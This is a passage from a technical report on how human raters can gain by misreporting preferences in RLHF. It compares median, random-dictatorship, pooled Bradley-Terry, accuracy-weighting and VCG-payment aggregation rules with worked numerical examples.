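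The example shows that a rater can manipulate Pessimistic Social Welfare, an algorithm that fits each rater's reward separately and maximises a cautious estimate of the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of whichever rater does worst and so gives every rater a reason to appear badly off. They kept the same actions but gave rater 2 the weights (1/2, 1/2). With honest reports, the algorithm again selects a, which is worth 1/2 to both raters, while b is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2. If rater 1 claims (1, −1), a appears to be worth 0 to rater 1, and the algorithm switches to b.

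### One rater against ten

The loss in the two-rater example is modest, but Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single liar can eliminate almost all welfare. Their construction works with any number of raters. Suppose there are eleven. Ten care only about the first of three features, with weight 1, and the eleventh cares only about the second, also with weight 1. Nobody cares about the third. Action a has features of about (1, 0, 0), and action b has about (0, 0.01, 1). If all the raters report honestly, the policy chooses a, which is worth 1 to each of the ten and nothing to the eleventh.

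Now the eleventh rater claims to care only about the third feature, with weight 10. That claim implies a reward of about 10 from b, which matches the other raters' combined reward from a, and the exact feature values in the construction put b ahead. The eleventh rater gains 0.01 by lying, while the other ten lose all their reward, so average welfare falls from 0.91 to 0.0009. Making the 0.01 smaller can make the ratio arbitrarily bad. The published proof sums the raters' rewards, although welfare is defined as their average, so its figure for the absolute loss is k times too large, but the ratio is unaffected.

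The attack works only if the liar claims a preference as strong as everyone else's combined and the algorithm fits each rater's reward separately, since a separate fit lets one person report a reward gap of 10. The ordinary pooled reward model from the start of this report is harder to manipulate, because a rater can do no more on any one comparison than choose the same side every time. Suppose all eleven raters compare a with b directly, and each of the other ten picks a 73% of the time. An honest eleventh rater picks a about half the time and a liar almost never, so lying lowers a's share of the pooled labels from 71% to 66%, and a still wins easily.

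### Why honesty is expensive

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any rule under which raters never gain by lying has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of raters and the best policy is worth about 1. Even with unlimited data, the worst-case loss is at least half the welfare with two raters and at least 99% with a hundred.

The proof turns the learning rule into a voting rule. Given ballots that rank m candidates, it creates one action for each candidate and gives every action its own feature. Each voter becomes a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second at 1 − δ for some tiny δ, and the rest at close to nothing. The candidate whose action the learning rule selects wins the election. If raters cannot gain by lying to the learning rule, then the voting rule also gives voters nothing to gain by lying.

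The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if three or more candidates can win an election and no voter can ever gain by casting a false ballot, the voting rule must be a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one fixed voter. A strategyproof learning rule without randomness must therefore either follow a single rater or have at most two actions that it can ever select.

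A dictatorial rule and a rule that can select only two actions can both give low average welfare. Suppose there are five raters and four actions, and δ is 0.01. Rater 1 values action 1 at 1 and action 2 at 1 − δ, while the other four value action 2 at 1 and action 1 at 0. If rater 1 is the dictator, action 1 wins with an average welfare of 0.2, while action 2 would have given 0.998. The loss is 0.798, and it approaches 4/5 as δ shrinks. Now suppose the rule can select only action 1 or action 2, and all the raters like action 3 best and action 4 almost as much. Actions 1 and 2 are their last two choices, worth at most δ to each rater, so average welfare is at most 0.01 out of a possible 1.

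Adding randomness does not solve the designer's problem. Gibbard's 1978 theorem implies that a strategyproof randomized rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules confined to a fixed pair of candidates. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which such lotteries perform badly. Each of five raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the rest, and all share a second choice, a compromise worth 0.99 to each. A randomly drawn dictator selects someone's favourite, so average welfare is about 0.2. The pair rules might select the compromise, but if it could be any one of a thousand actions, their pairs will rarely include it.

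It follows that the welfare ratio of a strategyproof rule is at most 1/k in the worst case. This bound depends on assigning zero utility to the least-liked actions, as the proof does. With that zero point, the bound cannot be lowered, because the designer can achieve 1/k by picking one of the k raters uniformly at random and doing what that rater wants. Each rater then gets their own favourite with probability 1/k, and so keeps at least 1/k of the utility the best policy would have given them.

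### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape the theorem by limiting the problems to which their algorithm applies. They call the algorithm Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make a rater's answers most probable. It has five steps:

1. Fit a separate list of weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the rater reported from. The region shrinks as n grows.
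3. Pick one list of weights from every rater's region and take the median separately for each feature. Repeat for all possible picks to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under whichever of those medians is worst for it.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose three raters give politeness the weights 2, 0.5 and −1. The mean and the median are both 0.5, so either rule favours polite answers. If the third rater claims −100, the mean drops to −32.5 and the system becomes rude, but the median stays at 0.5. The third rater could move the median only by claiming a weight above 0.5, which would make the system more polite, the opposite of what they want. The median also prevents the attack on ten raters, because ten of the eleven reported weights on the third feature are zero, so the median is zero whatever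 the liar claims.

Taking the median weight for each feature does not by itself stop raters from gaining by misreporting. Take the two actions from the first example, a at (1/2, 1/2) and b at (3/4, 0), and three raters with weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so a wins with a score of 0.45 against 0.375 for b. Rater 1 prefers b, valuing it at 0.75 and a at 0.7. If rater 1 reports a weight of 0 on the second feature, that feature's median falls from 0.4 to 0 and b wins. Average welfare drops from 0.57 to 0.5. Rater 1 could move the median because it was rater 1's own weight, and benefited because b gives up some of the second feature for more of the first.

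The algorithm therefore needs an assumption that rules out such trade-offs. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature values that policies can reach fill a box (a hyperrectangle), so the developer can set each feature's average anywhere in its range without affecting the others. In the last example, some policy would then reach (3/4, 1/2), the top of both ranges, and all three raters would be content with it.

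When the achievable feature values form a box, the best policy for any list of weights pushes each feature to the top of its range if its weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. The problem therefore splits into d separate decisions with two options each. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to choices between two options, and majority voting is a fair and strategyproof way to make them. A positive median weight means that most raters want more of the feature, so with enough data the algorithm decides each feature by majority vote. The elections in the impossibility proof do not satisfy the box assumption, because a policy there can raise the probability of one action only by lowering that of others.

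### What the algorithm guarantees

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a best choice. Because the developer has to estimate them, a small incentive to lie remains. A rater who slightly likes politeness may, through bad luck in the sampling, look like someone who dislikes it, and claiming to love it makes that mistake less likely. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a small chance of failure, rater i's gain from misreporting is at most

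C × κ_i × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

Here C is a constant. The bound falls by half when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The coverage coefficient κ_i is large if rater i's pairs give little information about some policy that the algorithm might choose. With a single feature that can reach 1, pairs that typically differ by 0.1 on that feature give κ_i = 10. Guaranteeing honesty requires good coverage of every policy, because the other raters' reports could lead the algorithm to choose any of them, whereas most guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset require good coverage only of the best policy.

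The constant grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. By the formula in the proof, raising that maximum from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound by about 30, and each rater would have to make roughly 870 times as many comparisons to bring it back down. Raters with strong preferences answer almost every question the same way, so their answers give little information about how strong those preferences are.

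A second bound covers welfare. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's suboptimality is at most

C₁ × √(d ln(k/δ) / k) + C₂ × k × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n) × κ*

where κ* is the worst coverage of the best policy in any rater's data. The first term is the price of using a median where welfare depends on the mean, and the second is the price of estimating weights from finite data. The same bound holds if raters exaggerate in the direction of their true preferences, since that only makes their signs easier to read.

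As the number of raters grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, they are equal when n = k³. With the 40 or so contractors Ouyang and colleagues employed, each would have to make about 64,000 comparisons to reach that point. The factor of k in the second term probably makes this number higher than necessary. The proof adds up the raters' errors, but if every rater's estimated weight on a feature is off by at most 0.1, the median is also off by at most 0.1, however many raters there are.

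The first term has a more serious problem. The preprint's proof relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean as the number of raters k grows, for any distribution without heavy tails. This is true of symmetric distributions but not in general. Suppose two thirds of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and the rest give it −5. The mean is −1.6, but the median is 0.1 however many raters there are. If the feature ranges from −1 to 1, the algorithm sets it to 1, which gives 3.2 less average welfare than setting it to −1, and adding raters does not reduce this loss. The claimed convergence to the best policy therefore requires the mean and the median to have the same sign on every feature.

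The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly anyone feels, but this also means that a majority's mild preference can override a minority's strong one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, while a minority need the grant badly. The median would match the majority's preference even if everyone reported honestly.

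No experiment has tested either bound. The full text contains only theory, and the abstract of the version Kleine Buening and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 lists theorems and the algorithm but no experiments. A test would have to search for the lie that most benefits a rater under the trained system. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that such searches can miss the best lie in auctions run by neural networks, which makes a rule look more strategyproof than it is.

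### Letting a random rater decide

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask which ways of combining known linear preferences are strategyproof, leaving aside the difficulty of estimating those preferences from noisy labels. Their main example is random dictatorship, in which the developer draws one rater by lottery, with chances fixed in advance, and does what that rater wants. Raters gain nothing by misreporting, because a report matters only if its rater is drawn, and in that case an honest report gets that rater the best result.

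Random dictatorship is one of a larger family of strategyproof rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the deployed system faces a stream of choices between two options. They prove that a rule is strategyproof if it settles each choice by a vote in which extra support for an option never makes that option less likely. Majority voting on each choice meets this condition. So does picking each option with probability proportional to its votes, which gives every rater the same expected welfare as random dictatorship. Like the median, such a rule counts which side a rater is on and ignores how strongly they state their preference, and it works because each decision has only two options. One fixed model that gives varied answers can match the lottery's average welfare for every rater, exactly or as closely as one wants, so the developer doesn't have to run a lottery for every question.

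The table compares three rules on a single choice between A and B with ten raters. Each entry is true average welfare relative to tossing a coin.

| Raters | Highest average reward | Median | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten prefer A by 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Six prefer A by 1 and four prefer B by 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.02 |
| The same, but one of the four claims to prefer B by 10 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.02 |
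| Nine prefer A by 0.1 and one prefers B by 1 | +0.005 | −0.005 | −0.004 |

When opinion is closely divided, random dictatorship loses much of the available welfare because it often sides with the minority, and the median does better. When a minority's strong preferences outweigh a majority's mild ones, both strategyproof rules do worse than a coin toss, but random dictatorship loses slightly less welfare than the median because the minority's choice sometimes wins.

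Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case welfare ratio of random dictatorship can be arbitrarily close to zero or below it. This is compatible with the guarantee of 1/k because the two results measure welfare from different zero points. The guarantee counts the worst action as zero, so no rater's welfare can be negative and the ratio is at least 1/k. Wojtowicz and colleagues count a coin toss as zero, so raters who dislike the outcome contribute negative amounts, which can cancel all the gains.

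The damage was smaller in real data. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences in four datasets, covering the allocation of donor kidneys, the distribution of donated food, dilemmas for self-driving cars, and answers from language models (2,387 raters). Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare in all four, and lost less where majorities were larger. In the language-model data, random dictatorship, the welfare-maximising rule and ordinary pooled RLHF each left some people worse off than random answers would have. The raters had no known reason to lie, so the comparison measures how much welfare strategyproof rules lose but not the harm they would prevent.

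### Pooled labels as an election

Most developers pool everyone's labels and fit one reward model instead of using a median or a lottery. Two analyses of this practice reach different conclusions about whether it encourages raters to misreport.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that whether raters gain by misreporting depends on noise in the labels. When raters answer according to Bradley-Terry, each gains by multiplying their true weights by any number above 1, and there is no best multiple. A rater who prefers A by 0.5 picks it 62% of the time if honest and 88% of the time after multiplying the weights by 4, and each additional vote for A moves the fitted model. In the limit, the rater always picks the preferred option, which looks harmless and which many people would call answering carefully. If every rater already does that, none can exaggerate further, and pooled learning becomes strategyproof.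 If each rater also supplies the same share of labels on every question, pooled learning is equivalent to random dictatorship.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also study raters who always pick the option they prefer, yet conclude that raters have a reason to misreport. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each response any score, the model ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores an option by the share of voters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. It is known to be easy to manipulate by misreporting preferences.

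Five raters compare four responses. Three rank them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 100% of those with C and D, an average of 87%. B averages 80%, so A ranks first. Now one of the two raters who prefer B starts choosing C and D, which had no chance of ranking first, over A, but still answers truthfully on A against B. A's average falls to 73% while B's stays at 80%, so the fitted model ranks B first, although three of the five raters prefer A.

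The two papers disagree because they assume different uses of the fitted reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a system that faces two options at a time and chooses between them with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume one that looks for the highest-scoring response among many. With many candidates, a rater can hurt a rival to their favorite by voting for weak alternatives, just as in an election. RLHF for language models is closer to the second case, because a model can give a vast number of answers to a prompt and training with a small λ concentrates on those with the highest scores. The reassuring result for pooled learning therefore probably does not extend to language models.

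Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range signals that raters disagreed or judged by different standards. The model would alert a developer to the Pell Grant problem, but it gives raters no new reason to be honest. Other researchers pay raters for honesty or adjust how much weight each rater gets. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider paying raters impractical in many real applications.

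### Linear rewards and informed raters

All the positive results for medians and lotteries assume that rewards are linear in features the developer already knows. These features can be complicated, which makes the assumption less restrictive. For example, the last layer of a neural reward model computes a weighted sum of features from earlier layers. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that if the developer freezes the earlier layers and trains only the last one, their guarantees hold exactly for the resulting class of models. If training also changes the features, or if the features miss something people care about, the guarantees apply only to the linear approximation.

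A developer can add features to capture more of what people want, but this weakens the bounds. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarised each language-model answer with 15 features, chosen because they were easy to interpret. Adding the product of each pair of features would bring the total to 120 and multiply √(d/n) by 2.8, so each rater would have to make eight times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee.

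With richer features, the achievable feature values may also not form a box. If politeness and caution each run from −1 to 1 and a third feature is their product, no policy can put the first two at their maximum and the third at its minimum. Even simple features can conflict, as when an answer to a question about drug doses has to give up some caution to be more complete. The median's guarantee of near-honesty requires that a developer can set each feature independently, which becomes less likely as the features become more realistic.

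The median also depends on how the developer describes the features. Three raters with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) have a median of (0, 0). If the developer instead recorded the sum and difference of the two features, which contain the same information, the median would correspond to weights of (0.5, 0.5) on the original features. Raters who can't manipulate the median by lying might still want to argue about the choice of features.

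A strategic rater must also know something about the rule and the other raters. The liar who defeated ten others had to find a feature that nobody cared about and that only the liar's favoured action had. A contractor who sees two answers on a screen has no list of features and can't see colleagues' preferences. An organised group with a stake in the system's politics could learn more, especially if the developer publishes the method.

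A rater who misreports can end up worse off after guessing wrong about the others. This can happen in the first example if there is also an action c with features (0.2, −0.5). Rater 1 claims weights (1, −1), expecting rater 2 to like the second feature. But suppose rater 2 mildly dislikes it, with weights (0, −0.5). Honest reports would have selected b, worth 0.75 to rater 1, while the false claim selects c, worth only 0.2. A rater who is unsure about the others may therefore prefer to be honest even under a rule that can be manipulated.

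Strategyproof rules do not need such uncertainty to keep raters honest. Under random dictatorship, a rater can do no better than to report honestly, even without knowing the lottery's odds, as long as their report cannot change those odds. Raters do have to believe that the developer is using the rule as described. When a rule averages reported rewards and there are only two options, a rater who prefers one of them can never lose by exaggerating that preference, even without any information.

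## Raters who exaggerate against each other, and weights or payments that discourage it

A single rater who exaggerates can shift an average a lot. If the other raters expect this, they have a reason to exaggerate too, and each must allow for what the rest will report. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a contest ends with all the players except at most one pushing their reports to the limit of what the rules allow, yet the average is sometimes exactly what honest reports would have given. A developer who wants honest reports can give more weight to raters whose answers later prove accurate, or charge raters for their influence.

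### A tug-of-war over an average

In the game, each of n players sends a report x_i to a receiver, which stands for the training algorithm. The receiver computes a weighted sum of the reports:

m = w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n

Player i wants m to be close to a target t_i and has loss (m − t_i)². The players report simultaneously, and they all know the weights and one another's targets.

Suppose two raters report numbers between 0 and 1 and the system takes the average. The first wants the average to be 0.4 and the second wants 0.6, so honest reports give 0.5. The first rater could bring the average down to 0.4 by reporting 0.2. The second could then raise it to 0.6 by reporting 1. The first would then need to report −0.2 to get back to 0.4, but the lowest possible report is 0. With reports of 0 and 1 the average is 0.5 again, and neither rater can bring it closer to their target by changing only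 their own report.

If the raters' targets are 0.7 and 0.9, honest reports average 0.8. In equilibrium the raters report 0.4 and 1, which average 0.7. The second rater would like to go higher but has reached the top of the scale. The first gets exactly the result they want by reporting 0.4, which is below the midpoint of the scale, for something they think deserves 0.7.

### Why reports go to the limit

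Multiplied out, player i's loss is m² − 2t_i m + t_i². When player i changes their report, only two parts of this change: m² and −2w_i t_i x_i. Now take one quantity for the whole group:

φ = m² − 2(w_1 t_1 x_1 + … + w_n t_n x_n)

Any change in x_i changes φ by exactly as much as it changes player i's own loss, so a player who reduces their own loss also lowers φ. Economists call a game with this property a potential game. Because φ is convex, or bowl-shaped, it has a lowest point on any closed and bounded range of reports. Wu and colleagues prove that the equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the lowest points of φ. There is either one such equilibrium or, if the bowl has a flat bottom, infinitely many.

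A rater whose report is strictly inside the permitted range could raise or lower it. In equilibrium neither change helps, so the aggregate m must already equal that rater's target. Since m can't equal two different targets, at most one rater reports from inside the range when all targets differ, and the others exaggerate to its limits.

Reports with several features have to reach the limit on at least one feature, but not necessarily on all of them. If two players disagree about the first feature and agree about the second, both exaggerate fully on the first, and their reports on the second can take any values that cancel out.

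Raters can reach the equilibrium without knowing each other's targets if they take turns, see the latest reports and choose their own best reply, as in the 0.4 and 0.6 example. Raters who want to push the result as far as possible in some direction, rather than bring it near a point, need even less information, because exaggerating fully is best for them whatever the others do.

### When exaggeration biases the average

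With two equally weighted raters on a scale from 0 to 1, the equilibrium result is the median of the two targets and the scale's midpoint, 0.5. Honest reports would give the mean of the targets. The two results agree if the targets are equally far above and below the midpoint, as 0.4 and 0.6 are. If the targets are 0.1 and 0.6, honest reports would average 0.35, but exaggeration produces 0.5.

The bias therefore depends on where the scale ends, which honest raters could ignore. If the scale ran from 0 to 1.6, the raters with targets of 0.7 and 0.9 would report 0 and 1.6, and the average would be 0.8, the same as if both had reported honestly.

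In equilibrium, in a large pool of equally weighted raters, those with targets above the average report submit 1 and those with targets below it submit 0. The average must equal the share of raters whose targets lie above it. If targets are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5, the same as under honest reporting. If they are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the honest average is 0.75 but the equilibrium average is 0.67, because raters with high targets have less room to exaggerate upward.

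Unequal weights create another bias. If the rater with a target of 0.4 has a weight of 0.7 and the rater with a target of 0.6 has a weight of 0.3, honest reports would produce 0.46. In equilibrium, the first rater reports about 0.14 and the second reports 1, so the result is exactly the first rater's target of 0.4.

Even when the average is unbiased, a developer cannot tell a mild disagreement from a severe one, because raters with targets of 0.4 and 0.6 send the same reports as raters with targets of 0.1 and 0.9. This would mislead anyone who fits a separate reward model to each rater or uses the spread of ratings to flag contested answers.

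### A contest over a fitted reward model

Wu and colleagues tested whether raters also exaggerate against each other when they compare pairs of responses, since RLHF does not usually average numbers. They simulated two raters and represented each response by a single number y. A rater with ideal point θ gives a response a reward of −(y − θ)² and chooses between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The raters' true ideal points were −0.1 and 0.3, but each could answer as if theirs were anywhere between −1 and 1. Each rater labelled 10,000 pairs, with responses drawn evenly from −10 to 10. The system then fitted one ideal point to all 20,000 labels.

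| Step | Rater 1 answers as if at | Rater 2 answers as if at | Fitted ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.103 |
| Rater 1 responds | −0.536 | 0.3 | −0.101 |
| Rater 2 responds | −0.536 | 1 | 0.209 |
| Rater 1 responds | −1 | 1 | 0.024 |

The fitted point stayed close to the average of the two claimed points throughout, so the theory predicted the outcome well. That point ended near 0, the midpoint of the permitted range, rather than near the honest average of 0.1. This shift helped rater 1, whose distance from the fitted point fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and hurt rater 2, whose distance rose from 0.20 to 0.28.

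The simulated raters could do things that contractors can't. Rater 1 found the first reply by refitting the model six times with different false answers, and both raters could relabel all their pairs after seeing the result. The experiment shows that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit can reward mutual exaggeration, but not how often people exaggerate.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan try to make exaggeration costly by reducing the future influence of raters whose answers turn out to be wrong. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and each round has five steps:

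1. The system shows all the raters the same pairs of responses from the current model.
2. For each pair, rater i reports a probability x_i that the first response is better.
3. The system averages the reports by weight and trains the model on the result. It uses direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.
4. The developer deploys the model and learns which response customers preferred. The outcome p is 1 if they preferred the first and 0 otherwise.
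5. The system multiplies rater i's weight by 1 − α × (x_i − p)², with the squared error averaged over all the pairs in the round. The step size α sets how harshly it punishes errors.

Honesty is best here because of the squared error. A rater who believes that the first response will win with probability q expects an error of

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest at x = q. If q is 0.7, an honest report has an expected error of 0.21 and a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.30.

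*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) compares its weight update with Hedge, a standard algorithm that multiplies a rater's weight by exp(−η × squared error). The exponential can make a dishonest report give the highest expected weight. With one question per round and η = 1, a rater who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.81. This incentive to exaggerate almost vanishes at realistic settings. With η = 0.05 and 20 questions per round, the best report rounds to 0.70, so the flaw in Hedge matters more in theory than in practice.

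The same paper shows a larger problem with methods that estimate reliability from agreement alone, without checking answers against a later outcome. Suppose five workers each start with an assumed reliability of 0.7 and four of them answer yes. Under one standard version of the method with a uniform prior, the fifth worker's estimated reliability becomes 0.66 if they answer yes and 0.36 if they answer no. A worker who privately believes the answer is no would therefore get a higher estimate by answering yes.

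### Lasting and vanishing regret

With N raters and T rounds, Hao and Duan prove that their mechanism's regret relative to the best single rater is at most

3 × √(T ln N / 2)

if α is (2/3) × √(2 ln N / T). Average regret per round therefore approaches zero as T grows.

Plain averaging has no such guarantee because it gives every rater the same weight, regardless of past accuracy. Suppose one of five raters always predicts the outcome perfectly and the other four always predict the opposite. The average is off by 0.8 in every round, for a squared error of 0.64, while the perfect rater's error is 0. With accuracy weights and an α of 0.053, the value for 500 rounds, each bad rater's weight falls to 0.004 after 100 rounds and the system's squared error falls below 0.001. The median does worse than the average in this example because it always equals the four bad raters' prediction, which gives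 it an error of 1 in every round.

Neither failure requires anyone to lie. The lasting regret comes from ignoring raters' accuracy, and it arises in worst-case sequences. In other cases, the average of the ratings can be more accurate than any individual rater. If five unbiased raters make independent errors with a mean square of 0.09, the mean square error of their average is 0.018. A system that gradually hands control to one rater would lose that advantage.

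Hao and Duan also call the median untruthful. This is compatible with the older result that a median encourages honesty, because that result assumes raters want the outcome to be near their own view. In the 2024 model, raters instead want the system to select their report, so they all converge on some common number, whether or not anyone believes it.

The regret bound is also weak over the time scales that developers care about. With five raters, it allows an average regret of 0.27 per round after 100 rounds. A system that always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25, so its average regret could not exceed 0.25. If rounds are weekly, as in Hao and Duan's example, the guarantee is uninformative for more than two years. The bound covers the worst case, so actual performance can be much better.

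### Simulations of accuracy weights

The 2024 simulations used Reddit posts and a model trained to summarise them, but Hao and Duan generated both the raters' preferences and the later outcomes at random. With five raters, 100 rounds and 50 pairs per round, the order of the weights came to match the order of the raters' accuracy. With 100 raters, average regret fell towards zero with accuracy weights but stayed flat with the average and the median.

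In their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan simulated five workers who answered 20 questions per round. The best worker's reports missed the outcome by at most 0.1, and the others' missed by 0.45 to 0.85. After 500 rounds, the best worker held over 90% of the total weight. The test was easy because no other worker did noticeably better than chance.

They also designed a version for platforms that can question only one worker per round. It picks a worker at random, with probability proportional to weight, and updates only that worker's weight. Regret still grows no faster than the square root of T, but learning takes longer. After 2,500 rounds, the best worker's chance of being picked was close to 80%.

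Hao and Duan's test with a language model involved no human raters. Five radio receivers reported the probability that a transmitter was using each of four Wi-Fi channels, and GPT-2 learned to answer "busy" or "idle" from their combined reports. Over 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions, accuracy weights gave a higher win rate than any rival method. The win rate was the share of questions that the trained model got right and the original model got wrong, so it counted the errors that training fixed but not those it introduced. Hao and Duan attribute Hedge's poor result to untruthful reports, but with thousands of examples per round Hedge gives almost no reason to exaggerate, so something else probably contributed.

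### What counts as a right answer

Accuracy weights need an outcome that arrives later and that raters do not control. The crowdsourcing paper gets one by asking about facts instead of preferences. A navigation app, for example, can ask drivers whether a road is congested and later check their answers against road sensors. If the check is wrong with probability ε, independently of the reports, a worker's best report moves by at most ε. When ε is 0.1, a worker who believes 0.9 does best by reporting 0.82. The bound on average regret also rises by 2ε, or 0.2 here, which is most of the 0.25 that a system could guarantee by always answering 0.5.

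Few chatbot requests have an outcome that a sensor can measure. If customers' choices are used as the outcome instead, the mechanism gives more weight to raters who predict those choices. A rater who prefers a frank answer but expects customers to choose a flattering one gains weight by endorsing the flattering one. The mechanism therefore encourages misreporting, under the definition used here. The noise guarantee also doesn't cover errors that all lean the same way, because it assumes that mistakes are independent across questions.

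The honesty proof assumes that raters value weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about what the final policy does, not about intermediate estimates. Such a rater might give up some weight to influence an important round. In a pool of five equally weighted raters with α = 0.053, someone who believes 0.7 and reports 1 moves the average by 0.06 and loses about half a percent of their expected weight. Doing this in all 500 rounds would leave them with 9% of the weight that honesty would have earned, so the mechanism deters constant exaggeration much better than occasional exaggeration. In the last round, exaggeration carries no penalty because there is no future influence to lose.

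### Charging raters for their influence

Payments can make honesty the best choice without any later outcome to check. The usual method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. It picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss that their participation imposes on the others:

charge to i = (others' best total value without i) − (others' total value with i)

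In the earlier example of two raters with targets of 0.7 and 0.9, suppose each rater's loss in money is the squared distance between their target and the system's choice. Without the first rater, the system would choose 0.9 and the second would lose nothing. With honest reports from both, it chooses 0.8 and the second loses 0.01, so the first pays a charge of 0.01. The first rater also loses 0.01 from the distance, for a total cost of 0.02.

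If the first rater reports 0.5 to pull the average down to 0.7, their loss from distance falls to zero but the charge rises to 0.04. When the result is m, the first rater's total loss, including the charge, is (0.7 − m)² + (0.9 − m)². The charge makes the first rater count the other's loss as their own, so their best result is 0.8, which they get by reporting honestly.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply this approach to raters who divide 100% among several candidate answers instead of picking one. Each rater wants the pooled percentages to be close to their own and the cost of taking part to be low. The mechanism sets that cost so that raters do best by reporting their percentages honestly, and the pooled result maximises social welfare as the model defines it.

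*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a full reward model. The provider maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rewards cannot be negative, and a group's highest reward must equal 1 (or its rewards must sum to 1), so no group can claim to care ten times as much as the others by scaling up all its rewards.

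Groups can still gain by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can do better by understating the reward it gives its least favourite response, as long as that reward is positive and the group likes some responses more than others. This holds whatever the other groups report.

Suppose a starting model gives answers A and B equally often. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.6, while group 2 values A at 0.5 and B at 1. Each group has one member, and the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with λ = 1. Group 1 can claim that it values B at 0. To fit the VCG charge to this setting, the provider adds the divergence penalty to the others' losses, as though the starting model were another participant.

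| | Group 1 honest | Group 1 claims B is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 47.5% | 62.2% |
| Group 1's true value | 0.790 | 0.849 |
| Group 2's true value | 0.762 | 0.689 |
| Group 1's charge | 0.020 | 0.122 |
| Group 1's value after the charge | 0.770 | 0.727 |

The charge makes an otherwise profitable lie lose money. Sun and colleagues also found profitable misreports in experiments with trained language models, and proved that honest reporting remains approximately optimal under the mechanism when the reported rewards contain small errors.

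### Whether payments are practical

Charges suit customers who already share the cost of a model. Contractors are unlikely to pay to label data, but a developer could subtract the charge from a fixed wage. The incentives would stay the same as long as the wage did not depend on their answers. There may be no cheaper scheme, because Sun and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, all payment rules that ensure honesty differ only by an amount that a participant's own report cannot change.

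Even with the wage, calculating a participant's charge directly requires knowing what the model would have been like without them. For the 40 or so contractors in a typical early project, that means about 40 more training runs, or a good approximation to them. Participants must also be able to express their stakes in money, which gives more say to people who can afford to pay. Hao and Duan add that billing is complicated, and that existing payment schemes handle a single round of reports, whereas raters who return every week have more room to manipulate. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, argues that developers still cannot avoid the choice, because any way of collecting feedback determines which preferences they observe and how much raters lose by being honest.

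### Raters who work together

VCG charges make reporting honestly the best choice for each rater acting alone, but raters who coordinate can defeat them. Suppose two allies have a target of 0.7 and a third rater has a target of 0.1. The system averages the three reports and charges each rater by the VCG rule.

| Allies' reports | Average | Distance cost to an ally | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
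| Both report 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| One reports 1 (that ally's costs) | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Both report 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

An ally who exaggerates alone pays more than they would if they reported honestly. If both allies exaggerate, each one's false report makes the other's influence look less harmful, so their charges stay low. The third rater's distance cost then rises from 0.16 to 0.36, and the total for all three raters rises from 0.24 to 0.36.

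The median is more robust to collusion here. Hao and Duan cite a classical result that when the median sets a single number and each rater wants it near their own target, no group can lie together so that every member benefits. In this example, honest reports already give a median of 0.7, the allies' target, so the allies have nothing to gain by lying. The third rater is no better off than under collusion, because the median doesn't protect a minority.

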